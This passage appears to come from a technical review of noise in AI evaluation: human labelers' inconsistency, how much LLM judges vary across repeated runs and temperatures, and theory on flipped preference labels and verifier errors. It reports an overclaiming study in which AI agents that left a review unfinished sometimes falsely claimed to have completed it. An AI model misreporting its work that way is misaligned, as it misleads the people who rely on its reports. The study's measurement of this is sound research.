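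*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a rare retest of preferences between AI answers. Ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 cases. They did so in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called one answer "much better" and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". The gap could easily be chance in such a small sample, although the Bradley-Terry model also predicts less consistent choices when two answers are close in quality. The study then used only the "much better" comparisons to test models.

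A labeler who picks their usual favorite of two options 80% of the time would have a retest rate of 68%. Two such labelers with the same favorites would also agree with each other 68% of the time. Agreement of around 70% between labelers could therefore come entirely from unstable choices, without any difference in values. To tell instability from a difference in values, a project has to measure how often labelers agree with themselves and with each other on the same items.

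In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to score how similar two AI responses were. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was 0.606 for similarity of form but only 0.329 for similarity of meaning. When annotators saw some pairs again much later, with the order reversed, every new score was within one point of the old one. This suggests that annotators had stable but different ideas of what "similar" meant. The test is lenient, however, since two scores picked at random from a five-point scale are within one point of each other 52% of the time.

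A labeler's consistency over time can also differ between parts of the same task. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports on one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

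Ghafouri and colleagues, who argue that many labels don't record a real preference, looked for labelers contradicting themselves in two existing datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), from the conversations of 1,500 people with 21 language models. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a score from 1 to 100 that they didn't see.

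Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). Both figures include cases where the person may have had a good reason to score the items differently.

In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical answers. In the other 70, the person scored two different answers to the same prompt. The inconsistency rate was 54.9% in an appendix check of a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, and it hardly changed whether the prompts were identical or only loosely similar. Most pairs in the larger pool are probably different models' answers to one prompt, because the first turn of a PRISM conversation shows up to four such answers together.

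The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request to be more harmful than the other in four of the seven. In one of these four, both requests ask how to gain a child's trust online, but the child is younger in one. A rater who scored the more harmful request at least 15 points higher made the expected distinction, but was still counted as inconsistent. The appendix's breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were of this kind.

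The three remaining pairs ask for essentially the same thing in different words, so they are a better test. On these, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. At the extreme, one person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average score for the reworded version was also 14.9 points lower. Random inconsistency would leave the averages about equal, so either the wording swayed people in the same direction or they saw a real difference between the requests. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

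For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. The scores in each case differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. The researchers classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, the two kinds of weak opinion described earlier. Four were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for an answer that just repeated the user's words. The remaining case was a real but unsettled view.

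In one example, a user says "Hello" and one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. In another, offered as a case of a constructed preference, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind.

PRISM's design may explain some of these cases more simply. Kirk and colleagues report that scores cluster at 1, 50 and 100, and that 50 means the participant didn't move the slider, so the middle score for the greeting may not be a judgment. From the second turn onward, PRISM also shows participants two answers from the same model, which will sometimes be identical. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, so some of the "repeats" were probably identical answers shown on the same screen. Different scores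 for those would indicate carelessness or an arbitrary choice rather than a change over time.

The classification also has limits, some of which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They counted all 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about them. The link they found between bland content and non-attitudes therefore comes partly from how they sorted the cases. They also examined only repeats with large gaps, so the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

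### Do inconsistent labelers see less harm?

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters judged requests to be less harmful. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, and the more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. With about 100 raters, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.75 to −0.52, so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance.

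Its meaning is less clear, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the person's scores within the theme) / (variance expected for the same number of that person's scores picked at random)

This ratio treats variation within a theme as inconsistency, even when the requests differ. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every question about self-harm, while another gives 10 to a question about prevention, 90 to a request for instructions, and something in between to the rest. The first rater's ratio is zero. The second rater has a higher ratio and a lower average, although the distinctions are sensible and PluriHarms deliberately includes requests at every level of harm. The correlation could therefore arise partly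 because people who make finer distinctions within a theme also give lower scores on average.

The scale's upper limit could add to the effect, because a strict rater has less room to give different scores to requests near the top. In the invented example below, two raters see the same differences between eight requests, but the strict one adds 30 points to every score, up to the limit of 100.

| | Scores on a severe theme | Scores on a mild theme | Ratio, severe | Ratio, mild | Average ratio |
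|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Strict rater | 90, 100, 100, 100 | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

On the severe theme, the strict rater looks four times as consistent as the lenient one only because the scores hit the limit. Much of this effect cancels out in the average, because the limit also shrinks the strict rater's overall spread, which is the ratio's denominator. A ceiling can push the correlation in the direction Ghafouri and colleagues found, but it probably couldn't produce −0.65 alone unless most themes were severe. They don't report checking for this, for example by recalculating the ratio without scores near 0 and 100.

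### What filtering changes

Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a developer removed the less consistent raters. For each request they repeatedly drew panels of five and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as "harmful". According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the verdict on 18.6% of requests. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The abstract's figure seems to add the two results together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

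The abstract also states that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the two halves of the raters. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Removing a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, especially in a dataset full of borderline requests, and the paper doesn't report how many.

The simulation also can't show whether the new verdicts are more accurate, because PluriHarms has no true harm scores. Filtering removes many of the more permissive raters. That may correct an error if they were careless, but if they held a considered view that fewer requests are harmful, the filter mostly changes whose view counts. When Kirk and colleagues let a narrow group, such as men only, choose the best model in PRISM, people outside the group tended to be less satisfied with the choice. Even the most popular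 model in their US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown alongside others.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering labelers improves reward models. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) gives a little evidence about filtering items instead. Fifty people compared each pair of simulated robot movements, and training only on the pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully improve the robots' behavior. But a majority vote of 50 already averages out most individual noise, so filtering might help more in projects with one or two labels per item.

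Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and who rate clear cases consistently. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since people can pass such checks and still leave a slider untouched later.

Another objection is that a statistical model with separate settings for each annotator could account for the noise. They accept that such models exist but argue that different failures need different remedies, which is a good reason to find out what caused an inconsistency. They add that ordinary noise models handle one-directional errors, such as permissive ratings, badly. That point depends on the disputed correlation, and a model that estimates each rater's severity could still represent leniency.

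Ghafouri and colleagues argue that averaging over a large dataset doesn't remove systematic errors, although some people expect it to even out inconsistencies. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common the problem is or how much it affects finished models.

One proposal for measuring labelers' consistency is to repeat 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In the proposal's example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. The recommended minimum is 15 to 20 repeats per labeler. This would give a developer a good estimate of consistency across the whole workforce, but only a rough one for each person. A labeler who makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeated items could have a long-run consistency rate anywhere from about 60% to 90%, which is too wide a range to justify dropping most individuals.

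## How much AI judges change their verdicts when asked again

AI judges repeat most of their verdicts when given the same input again, and the changes are concentrated in close calls. How often a verdict changes depends on the judge, its settings, the wording of the prompt, and how busy the provider's computers are.

### Repeated runs of older judges

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times on each of three tasks, with the same prompt and settings. In the first task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. Krippendorff's alpha between runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3.

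The models were less stable on MT-Bench, where the judge reads two chatbots' conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. Their alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. In the third task, scoring summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek and Qwen gave fairly stable scores for coherence and factual consistency, but all three models had low alphas for fluency.

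Norman and colleagues got much higher alphas on MT-Bench, above 0.93 for at least twelve judges and 0.99 for a smaller Qwen 3 model. A smaller model from the same family is unlikely to be inherently that much more stable, so the gap probably comes largely from how the two teams set up their runs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer items and many more repeats. It had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of answers to each of 29 questions 50 times. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the two models' medians were 4% and 6%. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 10, while each had a flip rate above 20% on 8 questions. The highest rate on any question was 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

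Two features of the design push these figures up. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, and the judges' average scores for the two sides were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers between repeats, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate of about 50%. The flips therefore reflect both chance and position bias, which the study doesn't separate.

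Yagubyan reports that "A" won on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and treats this as position bias. But the paper uses "A" to mean both the answer shown first and the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. With a random order, these can't be the same, so the 72% might instead reflect a preference for the judge's own answers.

Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, studied numerical scores instead of choices. Five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored a company chatbot's answers from 0 to 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times each. Completeness scores varied most, perhaps because the judge has to work out what a full answer would contain. The spread was small on average but very large for a few questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave most answers the same accuracy score every time but switched between 0 and 1 on a few. Judges also sometimes broke the required output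 format, which led the software to record wrong or invalid scores, so some of the measured variation may come from these recording errors.

Averages over many items vary less than single verdicts. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of German public-sector tasks, GPT-4o mini repeated its judgments ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Those intervals are narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but they are about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

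### Newer judges

Several studies from late 2026 repeated judgments by more capable models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined AI agents that had left part of a review undone. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each agent admitted this, failed to mention it or falsely claimed to have finished. It judged 774 cases eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of them. The flip rate was 2.3%. In 43 of the 69 cases with split verdicts, the disagreement was over whether the agent had made a false claim or just stayed silent.

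In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models each graded the same project three times. The gradings differed by an average of 2 points out of 100 for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and by 3 to 5 points for the other five models. These differences matter when changes in quality are also small. The models also revised the projects over several rounds, and 76% of the third-round changes in the scores Gemini 3.8 Flash gave were smaller than the average difference between its repeated gradings of the same project, compared with 29% for GPT-6 Sol.

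The two judges in *Into the Unknown* (2026) differed much more in consistency. In this benchmark, AI agents carry out research that scientists have proposed. Each judge graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5% of the submissions the same overall grade all four times, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5.

These figures don't show how stable the judges are on single rubric items. Under the benchmark's strict grading, a submission passes a stage only if it meets every item, so one changed verdict can change the result. If verdicts are independent, a judge that repeats each one 99% of the time repeats a full set of 50 only 61% of the time. GPT-6 Astra always gave the same verdict on whether a submission passed the first two stages, but that means little because only one of the benchmark's 135 submissions passed both.

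*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares newer and older judges on the harder task of finding where an agent went wrong in a long record of its work. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer in all three passes on most records, while GPT-5.5 and the older o3 did so on fewer than half. This suggests that newer models are steadier, at least among one company's models, but the test was small and covered only one task.

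In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 graded 15 handwritten university exams twice, and the two sets of marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.96. But both times, it gave higher marks on average than the human grader.

### Are people more consistent?

Yagubyan compares the judges' 86% self-consistency with the 81% agreement between human labelers in Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench study. But the 86% is how often one run matches the same judge's most common verdict, while the 81% is how often two people agree once ties are excluded. Based on Yagubyan's flip rates, two runs of the same judge would agree roughly 80% of the time. The two studies also used different pairs of responses.

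Haldar and Hockenmaier's comparison is closer because it uses the same conversations and the same statistic for people and models. On MT-Bench, alpha was 0.48 between different people and 0.27 to 0.56 between runs of the same AI judge. Two runs of Llama 3.1 agreed less than two people did, even though differences in taste can lower agreement between people but not between runs of one judge with the same prompt.

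A fair comparison of people and AI judges would require people to repeat the same judgments, but Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks don't include such data. The small retest of human preferences described earlier used different pairs, so it can't show which are more consistent.

### Sampling temperature

The most familiar source of variation is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word). It gives every possible next token a score z, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

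P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose a judge has to write either "A" or "B", and at a temperature of 1 it writes "A" 60% of the time. At 0.5, it writes "A" 69% of the time. At 0, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the judge should always write "A".

Lower temperatures usually make verdicts steadier. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between a response's average score and its intended level of sycophancy was about 0.88 at every temperature. This was an easy test, because the responses came from three widely separated levels and averaging had already removed much of the noise.

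Setting the temperature to 0 reduces variation more in some models than in others. Lau found that Gemini's variation fell almost to zero, while that of the Claude models barely changed. In Yagubyan's tests, the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's computing, but position bias could explain some of them if the order of the answers still varied in these runs. One question still had a flip rate of 50%, the rate a judge would produce by always picking the first answer.

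Some newer models can't be run at low temperatures. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) describes a system that graded 23 students' programming notebooks five times. With GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, 65.2% of students got the same total every time. With GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, 13.0% did, and one student's totals differed by as much as 5 points. The models differ in other ways, so temperature may not explain the whole gap.

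Temperature 0 can also make errors more frequent. In the example above, the judge picks "A" every time instead of 60% of the time, so if "A" is wrong, the judge is always wrong. *GYROval* (2026) quotes a similar warning from Miller, who argues that a lower temperature can reduce random variation by "injecting bias into the estimator."

Haldar and Hockenmaier concluded from weak evidence that turning off sampling made their judges less accurate on the summary-checking task. Accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in the average single run, and for each of the three models the drop was no larger than the ordinary variation between runs.

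### Wording, scale and order

Small changes to a prompt can alter an AI judge's verdicts more than rerunning the same prompt does. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured both effects at temperature 0. When the judge classified outcomes twice with the same prompt, Cohen's kappa between the runs was 0.95 in one test and 0.91 in another. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning lowered kappa to 0.68. Keeping the definitions but replacing the category names with neutral codes such as L1 and L2 lowered it to 0.57. The judge then never used the code for "posed but open", so it had apparently relied on the names as well as the definitions.

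Yagubyan also tested a second version of the prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Each majority came from 20 runs, so some majorities on very close questions would probably have changed even with the same wording. Rerunning the original prompt another 20 times would have shown how many.

The scale matters because it determines what counts as a change. When Yagubyan's judges scored answers separately out of 10, repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6. The difference between two single scores therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.85, more than twice the average gap between the paired answers (0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other). In a forced choice, the judge has to pick a winner even when the gap is this small and uncertain. On a fine scale, by contrast, a judge can change its score without changing its opinion much. If a judge uses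 only the ends of the scale, as Gemini did on some of Lau's questions, any change in its score is the largest possible.

Swapping the order of two answers can also change an AI judge's verdict more often than asking the same question again. Norman and colleagues found that about 6% of GPT-4o-mini's repeated verdicts on the JudgeBench benchmark differed from its majority verdict, but swapping the two answers changed 38% of its verdicts.

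### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

Even when a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, its text often varies between runs of the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why.

The cause starts with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Computers store most numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

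A verdict can then change in five steps:

1. A provider's server processes requests from many users together, in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.
2. To keep the chips busy, the software divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes, so it adds the same numbers in a different order.
3. Different rounding slightly changes the model's scores for the next token.
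4. If two tokens are almost tied, the small change can put the other one on top.
5. The model reads its own earlier text as it writes, so one different token can send the rest of the reasoning, and possibly the verdict, in another direction.

Thinking Machines Lab shows that a server returns exactly the same results if it receives exactly the same set of requests. But a user controls only one request in the batch, and the other requests can change its result, so the results look random to that user. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that the common explanation, that chips finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order, isn't the main cause.

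The lab demonstrated this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the lab rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

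The fix makes the model slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers. Customers of a commercial service usually can't choose the software that runs the model. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which *GYROval* also quotes, that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

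A judge can word its explanation differently and still reach the same verdict. According to *M-GATE* (2026), temperature 0 limits the variation to the few items on which the model rates two options almost equally, but reasoning models are more exposed because they write more text, which gives an early change more room to grow. That may help explain a result in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), where a judge assessed 400 code changes five times against a fixed rubric. Its verdicts varied less with reasoning turned off than with a medium amount of it. The comparison doesn't show which setting was more accurate.

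### An audit with standards set in advance

Unlike most of these studies, Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, decided beforehand how consistent their judge had to be. They wanted to know whether a judge could tell from an unfinished solution if the final answer would be correct, and they planned to stop if the judge was too inconsistent. It failed two consistency tests, so they published an audit of the judge instead.

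In the first test, a model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge, a Qwen model at temperature 0, saw the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a solution's steps and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. Zhu and Zhang ranked the four solutions by these probabilities and shortly afterward repeated the process for a sample of them. The median rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.40 across 31 usable groups, below the 0.90 they required.

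The probabilities changed little, by a median of 0.0067, but the rankings changed greatly because the solutions were practically tied. The closest two solutions in a group typically differed by 0.0000000003, about 20 million times less than the judge's ordinary variation, and 12 of the 32 groups in the sample contained exact ties.

Zhu and Zhang had created these ties by accident. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so the judge had no difference in correctness to detect. The median correlation was 0.77 when the judge was given half the steps. It was zero with a quarter of the steps, when the solutions had barely diverged, and zero again with all of them, when the judge could see the answers and gave nearly the same probability to all the correct ones. The 0.40 is therefore a worst case, and Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that judges may be more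 stable when comparing clearly different answers.

In an earlier version of the test, the judge answered with a letter, and Zhu and Zhang swapped which letter meant "correct" between repeats. The swap tended to reverse the ranking, giving a median correlation of −0.63. In the later version, they corrected for this by asking both ways and averaging.

In the second test, the judge ranked ten solutions. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, then sent the same requests again at least 24 hours later. They required 99% of the rankings to be identical, but only 78% were. This is a strict measure, since a change in the order of any of the 45 pairs of solutions counts as a failure. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap of adjacent solutions, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. The judge put the same solution first 95 times, so a developer who only needs the best solution would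 see far fewer changes.

Zhu and Zhang found that the rankings were almost as unstable within a day as between days, although they had first suspected that the provider had changed something overnight. When they repeated the 100 requests five times on each of two days, the median share of identical rankings was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days. Five more days of tests gave 81.5% and 81.0%.

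They then sent the requests to four providers, and separately to a model on a server they controlled. That server ran software designed to prevent batch size from changing the results.

| Where the judge ran | Identical rankings, same day or session |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 74.0% |
| Qwen | 77.5% |
| OpenAI | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek | 87.9% |
| Own server, little load | 98.7% |
| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

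Each provider ran a different model, so the table doesn't show which provider's computing is most consistent. The last two rows leave out badly formatted rankings. Counting those as disagreements lowers the figures to 92.8% and 83.0%.

The self-hosted result is still informative because only the load changed. Disagreement rose from 1.3% to 10.8%, back into the range of the commercial services. A busy server can therefore cause instability of this size, though Zhu and Zhang can't tell whether it did so at the four providers. The result also shows that software advertised as insensitive to batch size needs testing under realistic load.

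Users would have had trouble noticing these changes from the information returned with the responses. DeepSeek returned the same system label throughout, even though about 12% of rankings changed. OpenAI returned 19 different labels in one day, but responses with matching labels agreed no more often than responses with different ones.

In a last experiment, designed to remove near-ties, Zhu and Zhang gave the judge 85 sets of solutions, each with one correct solution and nine with planted arithmetic errors, and had it judge every set four times. The judge's preference between the correct solution and a wrong one varied across passes for only 19 of 765 pairs. But it failed to put the correct solution first in about 12% of all comparisons. The 19 unstable pairs can account for only a small part of those failures, so most were mistakes the judge made all four times.

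### How many repeats are enough

Taking a majority vote over several runs reduces random changes in the verdict. With Yagubyan's two judges, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three votes raised this to about 90%, and reaching 95% took 11. The 14 stable questions needed 3 votes to reach 95%, while the 15 unstable ones needed 15 to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

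Simple probability explains why the last few percent take so many runs. The table assumes that runs are independent and that the judge has only two options.

| How often the judge picks its favorite | Votes needed for a 95% chance that the majority picks it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 70% | about 15 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

Asking an AI judge the same question a few times is worthwhile when it clearly leans toward one option. If its verdicts split close to 50–50, hundreds of votes would mostly show which option it picks slightly more often, so recording a tie is usually more sensible.

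In Zhu and Zhang's simulations, repeated sampling didn't make rankings consistent enough in one case but helped in another. They first simulated up to 500 samples for every probability in their test of nearly tied solutions, which would have taken 748,000 requests. The rankings never met the 0.90 standard in 500 attempts. They then simulated averaging each solution's position over several runs for the ten-solution rankings. Two such averages matched exactly 94% of the time with three runs each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine, compared with about 80% for single runs. They assumed that the judge's rankings vary around one stable order, so this second result wouldn't apply to truly tied solutions.

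Majority votes can also improve accuracy. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary-checking task, the majority of three runs matched the human labels 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more often than a single run did on average. For all three models, the majority also did better than setting the temperature to 0, which turns off sampling. That may be because a judge that reasons before answering can reach different verdicts through different lines of reasoning, and temperature 0 follows only one of them.

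Yagubyan suggests starting with 5 to 10 runs and adding more only for questions with split verdicts. This saves money, but the rule for adding runs has to be set beforehand. Zhu and Zhang warn against repeating a request until the verdicts agree, or discarding the ones that don't, because which data are kept then depends on the verdicts. They also recommend running a small trial before setting any consistency requirement. A trial costing about 3 yuan showed that their own 99% requirement was unattainable, but only after their two main campaigns had made nearly 53,000 requests.

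## What theory says about random and systematic rating errors

Random rating errors mostly weaken the training signal, while systematic errors can change what the policy learns. The mathematics is simplest for preference labels and right-or-wrong rewards.

### Randomly flipped preference labels

Suppose labelers prefer output A to output B with probability p, and careless slips then reverse a random share ε of their labels. The dataset records A as the winner with probability

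q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this formula to estimate the share of reversed labels in a dataset. If 20% of labels flip, the gap between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry model changes as follows:

| True preference for A | Recorded preference | True score gap | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
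| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If 20% of preference labels are flipped at random, the fitted score gaps between responses shrink, but the preferred response still gets the higher score. Large gaps shrink most, because the recorded preference can't exceed 80%, which limits the fitted gap to 1.39 in log-odds. The flip rate can be estimated only if it is below 50%, because a dataset with 70% of its labels flipped looks exactly like one with 30% flipped and the opposite preferences.

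In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) derives the same factor for training directly on comparisons, without a reward model. Random flips multiply the average update by 1 − 2ε but don't make the individual labels less noisy. When 20% of labels are flipped, the factor is 0.6, so a developer needs about 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels to measure a close preference equally well.

With more than two outputs, random flips preserve the order if raters compare every pair equally often, but can change it if they compare only some pairs. Suppose A scores 1.4 above B, B scores 1.4 above C, and D scores 3 above C, which puts D 0.2 above A. If raters compare only those three pairs and 20% of labels flip, the gaps shrink to 0.76, 0.76 and 1.22. A is now 1.52 above C and D only 1.22, so the reward model ranks A first.

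### Flips that depend on the item

Labelers probably make more mistakes on some items than on others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance that a preference label is flipped as depending on the content and on how the two responses relate.

Some uneven label flips do little harm. Yu proves that the training update still points in the right direction if flips become rarer as the difference between the options grows. In Yu's experiments, an overall flip rate of 25% barely affected training when the flips were concentrated near ties, but training collapsed when flips at the same rate were independent. In theory, independent flips at this rate only halve the signal, so the damage in practice can be worse than the formula suggests.

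Position bias is also fairly harmless to training if the order of the outputs is random. Suppose labelers wrongly reject the better output 10% of the time when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. With random order, the better output in every pair has the same chance of being wrongly rejected, 20% on average. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that random ordering reduces unequal error rates for the two positions to one equal rate.

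Label flips can reverse a ranking when their rate depends on the content, even if every flip rate is below 50%. Suppose labelers compare outputs A and B only with a third output, C, and A is a technical answer that they often misjudge.

| | True preference over C | Flip rate | Recorded preference over C | Fitted score above C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 77% | 1.21 |

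A is the better answer, but the reward model ranks B above it. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the wrong order more certain. If the flip rate on a kind of pair exceeds 50%, even a direct comparison favors the worse answer. This can happen in a dataset with few errors overall. For example, if 60% of labels flip on 5% of the pairs and none flip elsewhere, only 3% of all labels are wrong.

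Correcting for flipped labels can make a fit less accurate when no labels are flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ran simulations that measured the angle between the true and fitted directions of preference, because the direction determines every ranking. With no flips in the data, a fit to the correct labels had an average error of 0.16, while three methods that assume some labels are flipped had errors of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.72.

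### Wrong verdicts in right-or-wrong rewards

A verifier that gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one can make two kinds of error. It accepts some wrong answers (false positives) and rejects some right ones (false negatives). If FP and FN are the rates of these errors, the average rewards are

- right answer: 1 − FN
- wrong answer: FP
- difference: J = 1 − FN − FP

Youden's index, J, is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Because GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, only the difference in reward between right and wrong answers affects training.

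Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J does over a whole training run. Let p now be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest case, with one way to be right and one way to be wrong, p changes on average at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which GRPO divides by. Everything except J is positive, so the policy gets better if J is above 0, stalls if J is 0 and gets worse if J is below 0. The paper's name comes from its claim that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate, as long as J stays positive.

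Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They treated unit test results as the truth and flipped them at random. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, with eight attempts per problem. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 separate problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training | Change (points) |
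|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of learning matched the theory. The experiment doesn't show whether noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

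They estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one, but their late-stage formulas give a much larger slowdown. With false-positive and false-negative rates of 25% each, reducing wrong answers to 1% takes about 4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them to 0.1% takes about 14 times as long. When a perfect verifier accepts nearly every answer, σ is tiny, so dividing by it magnifies the signal from the few remaining mistakes. False negatives keep σ large, which prevents this magnification. For a developer with a fixed budget, a slowdown that large means lower final accuracy.

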